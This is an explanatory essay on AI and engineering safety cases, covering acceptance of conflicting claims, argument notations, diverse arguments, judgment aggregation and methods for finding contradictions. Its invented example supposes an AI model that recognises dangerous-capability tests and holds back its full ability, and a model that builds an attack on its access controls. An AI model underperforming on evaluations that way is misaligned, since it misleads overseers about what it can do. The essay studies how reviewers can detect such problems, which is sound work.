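# Whether a set of safety claims can be accepted while its individual claims conflict

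## Safety cases, conflicting claims and what it means to accept them

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft, and in the last few years some AI developers have included them in their safety policies. A large safety case contains many claims, usually from several teams, and the method does not guarantee that they can all be true together. Someone may then have to decide what to do with claims that each look well supported but contradict each other.

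Definitions of a safety case vary a little between industries. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure in the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety manual, repeats the ministry's standard wording, which requires the argument to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a particular use and setting. *Safety cases*, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, uses the term for all the documents an operator uses to justify nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life.

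Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, quote two definitions from the AI literature that are close to these but cover only the decision to deploy. They think that focus is a mistake. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of choices engineers made throughout its development, not because it got through test flights without a crash, whereas AI safety cases rely mostly on what developers find in the finished model. If they are right, a contradiction among claims about tests probably weakens an AI safety case more than it would an aircraft's.

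A safety claim is a statement in a safety case that can be true or false, such as "the model failed every dangerous task in the tests". Evidence is the recorded material that supports the claims, such as test results, analyses, design documents and operating history. The top claim is the conclusion that the rest of the safety case exists to support. The argument connects the evidence to the top claim. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes it as a hierarchy of small steps, each justifying one claim from evidence or from lower claims.

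Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses an insulin pump as an example, starting from the top claim "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use". He then has to specify which pump, what counts as routine use, and what "adequately safe" means (here, that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable). Below the top claim he puts one claim for each known hazard: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. He stresses that people writing a safety case don't assume the top claim is true by stating it, but set out to find whether it is.

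### Where safety cases come from

The UK nuclear industry began to use safety cases for reactor design after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. Rushby traces their wider spread to a committee under Lord Robens, which told the UK government in 1972 that those who create risks should be responsible for controlling them, and that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing methods. Two years later, an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. In 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167, and the inquiry that followed recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry. Within a decade of their adoption, reportable offshore accidents had fallen by more than 75 per cent. It is hard to say how much of that fall the safety cases caused, since the industry probably made other changes after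 Piper Alpha.

Early safety cases were prose narratives. In the late 1970s, the UK was considering an American reactor design whose shutdown system relied on computers. Engineers could find no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they began to require an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. But people kept writing safety cases as prose. Rushby quotes three safety engineers who complained in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases before they could see what the argument was. In a document like that, two claims far apart can contradict each other for years without anyone noticing. Separate, numbered claims at least let a reader check one against another.

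A bad safety case can be worse than none, because people rely on it. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the key dangers. As Hawkins recounts, the review concluded that a carefully prepared safety case would have saved the aircraft.

### Who reads them

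The nuclear regulator, ONR, treats the dutyholder, the organisation with the legal duty to keep the plant safe, as both the owner and the "prime user" of a safety case, and expects the document to allow for independent review as well. ONR's *nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) put more emphasis on use. It announced a single guide to replace two older ones, partly to return safety cases to their original purpose as practical, operational documents.

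Managers use a safety case to make a decision, and that decision affects what the case has to show. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked safety case for a coding agent at a company named RobotCorp, where a manager at a project gate must decide whether to fund more work. The safety case therefore claims that someone could later show the agent is safe to deploy, once the company has put the controls in place and the evidence has met its objectives. It doesn't claim that the agent is safe to deploy now.

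Under ASEMS, the official with authority over a military project may let it pass a milestone with gaps in the safety information, subject to "caveats", which limit how people may use the equipment. The official should consider who needs to know about the caveats, how to enforce them, and whether several caveats might interact to reduce safety. ASEMS also warns against rushing any of this because of pressure to reach the milestone.

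Rushby's largest worry about safety cases is that they may have very few outside readers, such as regulators, certification bodies and independent specialists. Whole professions scrutinise a published standard, but a safety case that a developer writes for one system may reach only its authors and the officials who must approve it.

### Consistency

Claims are consistent if they could all be true together. If they could not, they are inconsistent, or in conflict.

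Engineers also use "consistent" more loosely, to describe results that agree from one test to the next or documents that match. A rule in DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, is closest to the logical sense. It requires developers to ensure that the software's requirements "do not conflict with each other". That rule covers what the software has to do, but a safety case also contains statements about tests, people and surroundings, and those can conflict too.

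A set of claims is inconsistent if its members can't all be true. At least one of them must then be false, however good the evidence for each looked on its own, and one can establish this without knowing which one it is. Two claims can fit together awkwardly, or make each other less likely, without being inconsistent, because both could still be true.

### Believing, accepting, and accepting as a group

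To accept a claim is to use it as a basis for reasoning and action, which does not require believing that it is strictly true. A group accepts a claim when it adopts the claim as a basis for what its members do and say in its name, whatever each of them privately believes.

A person can accept a claim without believing it, or believe it without accepting it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example of each. Bas van Fraassen's scientist builds her research on a theory that she doesn't think is literally true. Michael Bratman's climber believes that his ladder is stable but won't accept that it is until he has checked, because so much depends on it. An engineer who feels sure of a valve but won't sign before the pressure test is in the climber's position. In both of the encyclopedia's examples, to accept something is to stop inquiring and act as though the matter were settled,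 while staying free to reopen it if new evidence turns up.

Rushby describes nearly the same attitude when he explains how evidence enters a safety case. Assessors weigh the evidence for a claim, and once it crosses some threshold, they treat the claim as a "settled fact" in the rest of the argument, even if they aren't certain of it.

Much of this vocabulary goes back to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). Cohen defines belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of including it among one's premises "whether or not one feels it to be true" (quoted in Gilbert and Pilchman, *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*). People choose their policies but not their feelings, so they can be held responsible for what they accept. This is why it makes sense to ask whether a safety board *may* accept a claim. Cohen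 similarly asked whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors cannot help believing or what they have decided to accept.

Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, adds that acceptance is relative to a context. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim for one purpose and not for another, even when it bears on both. The obvious way to defend a conflicting set on this basis is to accept some of its claims for one purpose and the rest for another.

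It is also disputed whether groups believe claims or only accept them. Gilbert and Pilchman describe Joe and Karen, who agree out of politeness that it's a lovely day. When Fred grumbles about the weather, Karen answers for both: "We think it's a lovely day!" Her answer seems correct even if neither privately thinks so. On Gilbert's account, the two have jointly committed themselves to believing it "as a body", and each can now rebuke the other for going back on it. Wray (2001), in *Collective belief and acceptance*, objects that this is a kind of acceptance, not belief, and that a group adopts it as a means to its goals.

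On both accounts, a board's signature commits the board and does not report what its members privately think. For a safety case, this shared point matters more than the choice of label. Wray's version should still make a reviewer a little uneasy, because a developer's goals usually include releasing the product. Gilbert and Pilchman also caution that distinctions drawn for individuals may not apply to groups. A lone scientist may sensibly work from a theory she disbelieves, but this is at best weak support for the idea that a company may do the same with a safety claim.

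### An invented example

The following example is invented. A developer has tested an AI model for dangerous abilities and wants to deploy it. The safety case contains five claims:

- **A:** These tests brought out the model's full ability.
- **B:** The model recognises these tests (it can tell that it is in a test and not in ordinary use).
- **C:** A model that recognises tests does not show its full ability in them.
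- **D:** The model failed every dangerous task in the tests.
- **E:** The deployment gives the model no access through which it could do severe harm.

The top claim is **T:** the model cannot do severe harm in this deployment.

A and D support T together. If the tests brought out everything the model can do, and it failed every dangerous task, then it lacks the abilities that those tasks demand. To conclude T, we must also assume that the tasks covered every ability the model would need to do severe harm in this deployment, as we do in the example. In the RobotCorp safety case, this kind of assumption would appear as a "warrant", a note of what a step depends on. E supports T separately, because however able the model is, it can't do severe harm if nothing within its reach would let it. Each separate route from evidence to the top claim is a line of argument, which engineers also call a leg.

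B and C support nothing here, but together they challenge A. The technical word for such a challenge is a defeater, meaning a doubt or counterclaim that, if it holds, undermines a claim or a step in the argument. ONR expects a safety case to identify its own potential weaknesses, and in Hawkins's method the people building the argument look for challenges to it at every step. Leaving out B and C would therefore make the safety case tidier but less honest.

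If we read C as a rule without exceptions, it implies for this model that if B is true, A is false. On this reading, A, B and C cannot all be true.

Any two of the claims A, B and C can be true together. If the model recognises the tests and does its best anyway, A and B are true and C is false. If models that recognise tests do hold back, but this one does not recognise that it is being tested, A and C are true and B is false. If the model recognises the tests and holds back, B and C are true and A is false. A, B and C therefore form a smallest conflicting set, a group of claims that cannot all be true but could be if any one of them were dropped.

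D doesn't help to choose among these possibilities, because a model that can't do the dangerous tasks and a model that can but holds back both fail them, with the same scores. E doesn't help either, since it concerns the deployment and not the tests. The conflict also doesn't show that T is false, because if E is true, then T is true whatever happened in the tests.

The developer's safety board now has claims A to E in front of it and is asked to sign T. The question is whether a responsible body may accept the whole set, and in what sense. A member who believes all five claims believes at least one falsehood. Acceptance seems less strict than belief, because the board could rely on A when it reads the test scores and on B and C when it plans the next round of tests. But T concerns one deployment, and the board signs for it once. Rushby would probably tell the board to resolve the conflict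 first, since he thinks it essential in safety cases to resolve conflicting opinions and reach consensus on the true state of affairs instead of somehow adding up the differences. A developer might reply with a distinction from historians of science, who call two claims compatible if they can coexist in what a given community accepts, whether or not they are logically consistent.

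## How many claims and several judges are combined into one conclusion

How much a conflict matters depends on how the conflicting claims bear on the top claim. In the invented example, the board can do without A only because E also supports T. So someone first has to lay out how each claim bears on T, which engineers usually do with a diagram.

### Drawing the argument

Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), one of two notations in common use, is named after the three parts of a safety case that it shows. An engineer can support a claim with a subclaim instead of evidence and argue for the subclaim separately, but every branch must end in evidence. *Safety Justification Frameworks*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, applies CAE to a simple control system that has to guarantee some condition in a nuclear plant. It splits the top claim into two subclaims, that the specification is adequate and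 that the software implements it correctly. Part of the second subclaim then splits into eight more, including that the operating system copies input values to the right places in memory and that the code that runs matches the source code the engineers examined.

The other notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), documented in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). Its "goals" are claims and its "solutions" are references to evidence. A "strategy" explains how the argument is made, and "context" elements define its terms. For the infusion pump, the strategy in Hawkins is to structure the argument around the identified hazards.

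CAE and GSN diagrams look alike, but Rushby (2020) points out in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* that an argument step in CAE has to justify the move from the subclaims to the claim, while a GSN strategy only describes how the argument proceeds. People often leave the GSN strategy out, so readers have to assume some obvious decomposition.

In either notation, the invented example has T at the top and two branches below it. The first branch has the claim that the model lacks the abilities needed to do severe harm in this deployment. Three claims support it: A (the tests brought out the model's full ability), D (the model failed every dangerous task), and the assumption that the tasks covered every ability that matters. The test records support D. The second branch has only E, which is supported by whatever evidence shows that the deployment gives the model no dangerous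 access. B and C are attached to A as defeaters.

Hawkins separates the "risk argument", which may contain only claims about the system and its parts, from "confidence arguments", which give reasons to trust the risk argument, and he links them at marked points on the diagram. A is a claim about the tests, so he would probably put it in a confidence argument, along with B and C. The main diagram would be easier to read, but a board member who read only that diagram would see no conflict.

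### Claims that must all hold, and lines that each suffice

The three claims in the first branch must all hold. Rushby requires the subclaims of such a step to together imply the claim above them, and he counts any assumption as another subclaim. He warns that one can't argue that an airplane is safe because its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. But if three subsystems finish within 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, the whole system meets a 10-millisecond limit, given some assumptions about how they connect.

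According to Rushby, evidence combines differently from subclaims. Several test results and reviews may each support a claim to some degree, and together support it more. Losing one of them weakens the claim, but it may still be acceptable, whereas losing a subclaim that the reasoning step requires leaves the claim above it unproven.

Hawkins requires less, because he regards most safety arguments as inductive, meaning that the lower claims make the upper one probable without guaranteeing it. On his view, a doubtful subclaim weakens the argument, and someone has to judge by how much. So the two authors would agree that a conflict over A weakens the first branch, but disagree about whether the branch still provides any support.

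The two branches themselves are alternatives. Written out, the structure is:

**T follows if (A and D and the coverage assumption) or E.**

Hawkins's key to GSN uses the same supporting arrow for "all of these" and "any of these", so a safety case should state in words which is meant. Otherwise a reader may think that T needs both branches and conclude that a conflict over A defeats it. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a board that takes two necessary claims for alternatives will approve a system when only one of them is supported.

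### Arguing from opposite suppositions

The two branches are compatible, though they can sound contradictory when people state them aloud. One team argues that the model lacks the ability to do severe harm. The other argues that T would follow even if the model had that ability, because it has no access. The second team supposes the ability only for the sake of argument, and a model can lack both ability and access.

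The lines do conflict if both teams assert their starting points outright. Suppose the second team tests the access controls by letting the model attack them, and reports that the model built a working attack, which the controls stopped. This result is good evidence for E, but if building such an attack is one of the abilities in question, it also refutes the first team's claim that the model lacks them. T may still be true because of E, but the board can no longer count two lines in favour of T.

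A simple check is to list what is asserted in each line, leave out what is only supposed, and look for contradictions in the list. A supposition made in one line also must not be used in another. Rushby lets a step rely on subclaims established earlier in the diagram because, he argues, every subclaim in a safety case must be true. That is reasonable for subclaims, but a step that relied on "the model has the ability" from the second team would be relying on something nobody had claimed.

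When two arguments start from opposite suppositions, the board may need both rather than just one. One might show that the model is safe if it can't recognise tests, and the other that it is safe if it can. Each covers only one of the two cases, so neither establishes T alone.

### When a second line lowers confidence

Engineers add a second line of argument, as they add a backup pump, in case the first fails. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, compare this to the saying that two heads are better than one. A UK defence standard suggested pairing a logical proof of correctness with statistical testing. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a mathematical model to find out how much confidence a second line adds.

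In one model, an expert uses two lines of evidence, testing and verification, to judge whether a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The testing evidence is a long run of tests without a failure. It assumes that the "oracle", which engineers use to decide whether each test succeeded, is correct. The verification evidence is a successful check of the software against its specification, and it assumes that the specification is correct. The two assumptions are connected, because someone who doubts the specification will probably doubt the oracle too.

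Confidence here is the probability the expert gives to the claim, updated by Bayes's rule as evidence comes in. If the oracle is correct, a system that fails with probability *s* on each demand passes *n* tests with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ. If the oracle is wrong, Littlewood and Wright assume pessimistically that any system passes. They make the same assumption about verification against a wrong specification. Good results may therefore come from a good system or from a wrong oracle or specification.

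The second line often helps. In one example, each line alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and the two together leave 0.045. This is still about three times the 0.014 obtained by multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent. The example is also favourable, because the specification and the oracle tend not to be wrong together. The expert starts with a 10 per cent chance that both are wrong, whereas independence would give 17.5 per cent. In another example they do tend to be wrong together, and adding verification to testing reduces the doubt only from 0.074 to 0.062.

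With some starting beliefs, favourable evidence lowers confidence. In one case, 17,921 tests without a failure lower the expert's confidence from 0.996 to 0.668. The expert was nearly sure of both the system and the oracle, but such a long run of successes is easier to explain if the oracle misses failures. Doubt about the oracle therefore rises from under 1 per cent to about 47 per cent. Confidence in the system also falls, because the expert thinks that a bad oracle and a bad specification tend to occur together, and that a bad specification makes a bad system more likely.

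The most awkward case has two lines that each raise confidence on their own:

| Confidence in the claim | Without verification | After successful verification |
|---|---|---|
| Without testing | 0.8001 | 0.9659 |
| After 10,006 tests without failure | 0.9996 | 0.9671 |

An expert who has seen only the tests has a doubt of about 0.04 per cent. Adding the successful verification raises it to 3.3 per cent, because this expert starts out believing that perfect software is rare, about 1 per cent of cases even with a correct specification, and that verification against a correct specification almost never passes imperfect software. A pass therefore means either that the software is perfect or that the specification is wrong. After both results, the probability of a wrong specification is about 3.7 per cent, up from 0.04 per cent after the tests alone. If the specification is wrong, the expert is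 nearly certain that the oracle is wrong too, in which case the 10,006 tests provide no evidence.

Littlewood and Wright never found the reverse case, in which testing lowers confidence that verification had raised, and they conjecture that it cannot happen in their model. They concede that some of the starting beliefs in the awkward case look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would hold them. Their pessimistic assumptions may also exaggerate the effect. The study therefore shows that a second favourable line of evidence can lower confidence, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

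In the invented example, D could likewise be explained by the model's inability or by its holding back. If the model also failed easier tasks that similar models manage, the board should become more suspicious, even though the scores would look safer still. E is separate from the first line only to the extent that its evidence is. If the developer's evidence for E is trials in which the model tried to get past the access controls and failed, then both lines assume that the model does its best when people test it, and B and C would cast doubt on both.

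### Three reviewers

So far one expert has weighed everything. A safety board has several members, and even if each of them is consistent, the board may not be. Suppose that three reviewers vote on two claims and on their conjunction:

| | The tests are valid | No dangerous ability was shown | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer 2 | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer 3 | no | yes | no |
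| Majority | yes | yes | no |

No reviewer has made a mistake in logic. But if the board adopts the majority view in every column, it accepts each claim and denies that both are true.

Majority voting on every claim can produce an inconsistent set of conclusions even when each judge's opinions are consistent. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) calls this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it earlier in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and he breached it. Two of three judges may find a valid contract and two may find a breach, while only one finds both. If the judges vote on liability, the defendant is not liable, but if they vote on the two issues and draw the conclusion, he is liable. The legal scholars worried about which procedure to use. List and Pettit are more interested in the inconsistency,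 and Mongin (2012) insists on treating the two problems separately.

With three claims, majority votes on the claims can support a conclusion that every judge rejects. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own a company and must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They ask whether the danger is serious, whether the guard would work, and whether they can bear the loss. Each worker answers no to a different question, so all three oppose the purchase. But each question still gets two yes votes out of three, so if they followed the majority on each question, they would buy the guard.

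The same problem can arise when the votes happen at different times. In another of their examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then has to decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. Similarly, when a board approves claims at successive milestones, its earlier votes may commit it by the last milestone to a conclusion that most of its members reject.

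### Why no better voting rule will do

List and Pettit prove that replacing the simple majority with another rule can't avoid all this if the new rule has to meet some modest-looking conditions. They assume that each member's judgments are complete (for every claim at issue, the member accepts either it or its negation), consistent (the member never accepts both), and deductively closed (the member accepts any claim at issue that follows from the ones already accepted). This sense of consistency is narrow, but together with deductive closure it guarantees that all the accepted claims could be true together.

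The theorem concerns groups of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, their conjunction, and its negation. No rule can guarantee that the group's judgments are also complete, consistent and deductively closed while meeting three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any combination of such judgments that the members might hold.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments.
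- **Systematicity:** the group's verdict on a claim depends only on the members' votes on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

The table of three reviewers shows why. Anonymity and systematicity together mean two claims with equally many supporters must get the same verdict. "The tests are valid", "no dangerous ability was shown" and "not both" have two supporters each, so the board must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If the board rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "both", which implies the first two claims it rejected. The proof for larger groups adds members whose votes balance out.

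A board therefore has to give something up. It could abandon anonymity and let one person decide, who would at least be consistent. Or it could require more than a simple majority. With three claims, counting each claim and its negation as one, a threshold of more than two-thirds prevents inconsistency. For three reviewers, that means unanimity. List and Pettit object that a group that needs so much agreement would rarely get anything done. Developers may disagree, but this seems less of a problem for a safety board than for a political party, as long as everyone understands that the system stays out of use without an agreed verdict.

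The dilemma also doesn't arise if the reviewers can be lined up so that, on every claim, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. With an odd number of reviewers, the majority then always agrees with the one in the middle. Reviewers who differ only in how strict they are can be lined up this way, because anyone who accepts a harder claim also accepts the easier ones. Specialists who are each strict about something different often can't, and safety board members are usually chosen for their different specialisms.

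### Voting on the parts or on the whole

Most boards will probably choose between two simpler procedures. They can vote on the separate claims and accept whatever conclusion follows, which gives up systematicity, or they can vote on the conclusion alone and take no collective view of the reasons for it.

Voting on the claims gives the board a shared argument that others can examine. But in the table above, it also leads the board to accept a conclusion that two of its three members reject. Voting this way gives a good deal of power to whoever draws the diagram, since different ways of splitting a conclusion into claims can produce different results. List and Pettit note that nothing independently determines which claims count as the premises.

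Voting on the conclusion reflects what the members think of the system as a whole. But in the table, it produces a refusal without an agreed reason. If the developer asks what to fix, Reviewer 2 will say that the tests revealed a dangerous ability, and Reviewer 3 will say that the tests are no good.

Several philosophers have asked which procedure is more likely to get the right answer. Bovens and Rabinowicz use Condorcet's jury theorem, according to which a majority of independent voters, each more often right than wrong, is more reliable than any one of them. They find that voting on the premises is always better if the aim is to reach the truth for the right reasons, and usually better if any reasons will do. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) reach a similar conclusion with a more general model, and add that voting on the premises is not always easy to carry out.

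These results concern correct answers in general, whereas a safety board should worry more about approving a dangerous system than about refusing a safe one. A small calculation shows that this matters. Suppose that each of three reviewers judges each question correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others and of their other answers:

| What the board is judging | It approves after voting on the parts | It approves after voting on the whole |
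|---|---|---|
| Two necessary claims, both true | 80% | 70% |
| Two necessary claims, one of them false | 9% | 7% |
| Two alternative lines, neither sound | 20% | 30% |

When both claims are necessary, voting on the whole argument is more cautious than voting on each claim. It lets through slightly fewer bad arguments but rejects more good ones. When the claims are alternative lines of argument, voting on the whole is less cautious. One reviewer may accept only the line about ability, another only the line about access, and the third neither. A majority then accepts T even though a majority rejects each line. A board worried about approving too much should therefore vote line by line on alternatives, and on the conjunction when all the claims are necessary. Real reviewers read the same documents and talk to the same developers, so their errors won't be independent, and the true figures could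 be much worse.

List and Pettit mention another option, which is to keep all the majority verdicts without drawing the conclusions that follow from them. They reject it because they don't see how such irrational judgments could guide action. A board that records its votes claim by claim and never compares them can end up in this position without choosing it.

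## Finding out whether the claims really conflict

Comparing a board's verdicts takes care, because claims that sound contradictory may concern different things. A set of claims may also be impossible to satisfy together even if no conflict is apparent. The easiest check is whether the claims concern the same thing, so it should come first.

### Whether the claims concern the same thing

A statement in a safety case usually gives an object some property in some environment. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, use this pattern to prepare safety cases for automatic checking. One of their examples is the claim that a drone's autopilot software is fit for purpose in its intended environment. Two such claims conflict only if the objects and environments match and the properties exclude each other. For an AI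 model, it helps to write down the version, the period and any threshold as well. These examples are invented:

| What to check | Two claims that seem to conflict | How both can be true |
|---|---|---|
| Version | "The model refuses to write malware." "The model wrote malware." | The second team tested an older version. |
| Setting | "The model has no internet access." "The model downloaded a file." | The first claim is about the deployment, the second about the laboratory. |
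| Period | "Nobody has got past the filter." "A tester got past the filter." | The first report ends in March, and the tester succeeded in April. |
| Threshold | "This hazard is rare enough." "This hazard is not rare enough." | One team allows it once in a thousand years, the other once in a million. |
| Meaning | "The tests brought out the model's full ability." "An expert got more out of it." | By "full ability", the first team means what an ordinary user can get. |

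The two limits in the threshold example come from a small safety case in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* (Rushby, 2013). There, a major hazard is "sufficiently mitigated" if it occurs less than once in a thousand years, but a catastrophic hazard only if it occurs less than once in a million years.

An explanation like this can reconcile two claims but still weaken the safety case. "Nobody has got past the filter" was true in March, but a board that signs in May can't rely on it. In the invented example, a developer might defend A by saying that "full ability" only means what ordinary users can get. A would then no longer conflict with B and C, but it would give less support to T, since an expert might use the deployed model too. Whoever narrows a claim should therefore rewrite it in the safety case and check that the argument still works.

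### What conflicts with what

Once it is clear that the statements are about the same thing, the next step is to find out whether the conflict is between claims, between a claim and evidence, or between two pieces of evidence.

Murugesan and colleagues say that "the software has no vulnerabilities" conflicts with "the software has residual security risks", and that one needs to know the field to see this. An engineer who counted careless users as a security risk might accept both claims.

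They illustrate a conflict between a claim and evidence with a borrowed safety case, meant to persuade a father that his son can safely ride to a football game with Tim, a college student. One of its claims is that Tim has had no accidents. If a testimonial praises Tim's driving but mentions a minor accident that never reached the official record, either the claim is false or the testimonial is mistaken.

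The testimonial and the official record don't conflict, because an accident can happen without anyone recording it. Two pieces of evidence conflict only if they give incompatible accounts of the same event. For example, two logs of one test conflict if one shows the shutdown valve open and the other shows it closed at the same moment.

Test reports on AI models probably seldom conflict in this strict sense. A model may fail a task on Monday and manage it on Tuesday, and both reports will be accurate. The contradiction arises when people conclude from the first report that the model can't do the task and from the second that it can. Stating the conflict this way shows that the claim of inability is the one to doubt, because a model that has succeeded once can do the task even if it sometimes fails.

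### Searching for the smallest conflicting set

Suppose that a set of claims can't all be true, and nobody knows which of them are responsible. Remove one claim and ask whether the rest could all be true. If they still couldn't, leave that claim out for good, because the conflict doesn't depend on it. If they could, put it back. After doing this for every claim in turn, what remains is a smallest conflicting set. For the five claims in the invented example, the search goes as follows:

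| Remove | Claims left | Could they all be true? | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E | yes | put A back |
| B | A, C, D, E | yes | put B back |
| C | A, B, D, E | yes | put C back |
| D | A, B, C, E | no | leave D out |
| E | A, B, C | no | leave E out |

One search finds one conflict, and there may be others. If another team adds claim F, "the model does not recognise these tests", which contradicts B, going through the claims in alphabetical order leaves only B and F, and the conflict among A, B and C stays hidden. Finding it requires searching the full set twice more, first removing only B, which gives no conflict, and then removing only F, which gives A, B and C.

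Comparing claims two at a time would miss this conflict, since any two of A, B and C can be true together. A team with a hundred claims could check all 4,950 pairs without finding it. Checking all 161,700 groups of three would find it but could miss conflicts among four or more claims. Rushby uses a standard example with four statements: Tweety is a bird, birds can fly, Tweety is a penguin, and penguins can't fly. Any three of these can be true together, but all four can't.

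Some automated tools nonetheless work on pairs. *A transfer learning approach for automatic conflicts detection* (2025) is about finding conflicts between pairs of sentences in software requirements. *Towards Energy-aware Requirements Dependency Classification* (2026) contains a prompt that tells a language model to label a pair of requirements "Conflict" if they can't both be satisfied and "Neutral" if they are unrelated or independent. A and B fit neither label, because they are closely related and can both be true.

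A reader may still feel that A and B conflict, probably because they are assuming C without noticing. Until someone writes C down, the safety case contains no contradiction for a person or a program to find. So for each pair that seems to conflict, it helps to ask what else would have to be true for the two claims to contradict each other, and to add the answer to the list as a separate claim.

The team can then ask whether it accepts this bridging assumption and whether the assumption has exceptions. If nobody accepts it, the claims don't really conflict. If models that recognise tests only *usually* hold back, then B is a reason to doubt A, but both can be true.

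### What a formal check can find

Rushby argues that people need machines for some of this work. He cites a study by William Greenwell and colleagues in which two reviewers examined each of three industrial safety cases. All three contained logical fallacies, but the reviewers differed considerably in which flaws they detected. Rushby proposes writing the argument in the notation of a theorem prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. This can largely remove doubt about the reasoning, which he calls logic doubt. Human reviewers are still needed to address epistemic doubt, which is doubt about whether the premises are accurate and complete.

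Rushby tried this on a short published safety case for a control system with three hazards. One paragraph gave evidence that the developers had built two protection systems to the required standards of rigour, but nothing connected that evidence to the hazards. He noticed the gap as soon as he began to formalise the argument, before the prover had checked anything.

He then gives each premise *p* a switch *d*, so that the premise becomes "if not *d*, then *p*". A reviewer who doubts the premise turns the switch on and checks whether the safety claim still follows. In the example, reviewers doubt that evidence about each protection system separately is enough when two hazards occur together. With that switch on, the proof fails. The developers add evidence from a similar system, which the reviewers also doubt. The reviewers then assume that at least one of the two lines of argument holds,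 and the proof succeeds. But the prover can't test that assumption, and Littlewood and Wright's results suggest that reviewers should be slow to accept it.

A successful proof also doesn't show that the premises are consistent, because in classical logic anything follows from contradictory premises, including that the system is safe. Rushby wants an automatic check that the premises left switched on don't contradict each other. In his small example, he could see by inspection that they didn't. When premises do conflict, some solvers can produce an "unsat core", a group of statements that can't all be true. If the group is larger than necessary, dropping claims one at a time will reduce it.

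Murugesan and colleagues built checks of this kind for Assurance 2.0, a method based on CAE that puts more emphasis on evidence and doubts. Their software translates a safety case into a logic program, and people add rules listing properties that no object may have at the same time, such as "safe" and "hazardous". A solver then looks for objects that break a rule. Other rules cover reusable pieces of argument, which may each be sound but conflict when combined. For a drone, one such rule forbids combining a piece about testing for one level of software criticality with a piece about code coverage for a different level.

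The solver would catch the conflict in the invented example only if someone wrote a rule that tests can't bring out the full ability of a model that recognises them. That rule restates C, so a person must already have thought of C. The solver could also miss a conflict if one team writes "the model" and another writes "the assistant" for the same system. Murugesan and colleagues report good feedback from people who tried the method on aviation and nuclear examples, but they don't report detection rates.

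A sceptic could reply that most errors in safety cases are about what the words mean, and that a solver that treats words as labels can't find them. There is no good count of errors to support "most", but the worry is reasonable. Rushby would answer that reviewers who no longer have to check the logic can concentrate on the premises. That is fair, but someone still has to translate the argument into formal logic, and a mistake about meaning made then will carry over into the formal version. A team short of time could formalise only the part of the argument where it suspects a conflict.

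### How many real defeaters are contradictions

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, classified the doubts that people had raised against published safety arguments. They searched for papers from 2004 to 2024 and found many partial safety cases that mentioned no defeaters at all. After they added their own work on small drones, they had six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of the authors independently gave each distinct defeater a code, then merged overlapping codes until they agreed on seven categories:

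- logical fallacies
- contextual defeaters, such as faults, human errors and bad weather
- problems with the validity of evidence
- problems with requirements
- structural weaknesses, such as a missing backup
- deliberate attacks
- uncertainty

Only two of the 38 sub-types in the taxonomy's tables, "inconsistent requirements" and "ignoring the counter-evidence", are directly about conflicting statements. A few others, such as ambiguous language, can produce apparent conflicts. Most of the rest are gaps in the argument or ways the system might fail.

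Even in the example of inconsistent requirements, the two claims can both be true. The drone's limit for radio interference is lower than the level the scan checks for, so interference could be too strong for the drone but too weak for the scan to detect. To show that this conflicts with the claim that the ground station will keep control, we need another bridging assumption, that such interference will occur.

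The taxonomy's 38 sub-types are kinds of defeater, so they don't show how often contradictions occur. The sample is also only six arguments, and authors tend to remove obvious contradictions before they publish. As a checklist, the taxonomy would help a reviewer more with finding missing considerations than with finding conflicting claims.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording a defeater after someone has found it. They drew 16 criteria from 46 papers and arranged the form around the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. Several fields, including those for operating conditions, affected claims and underlying assumptions, help with the checks described above. The "version" field refers to the version of the defeater, so a reviewer should record the system's version separately.

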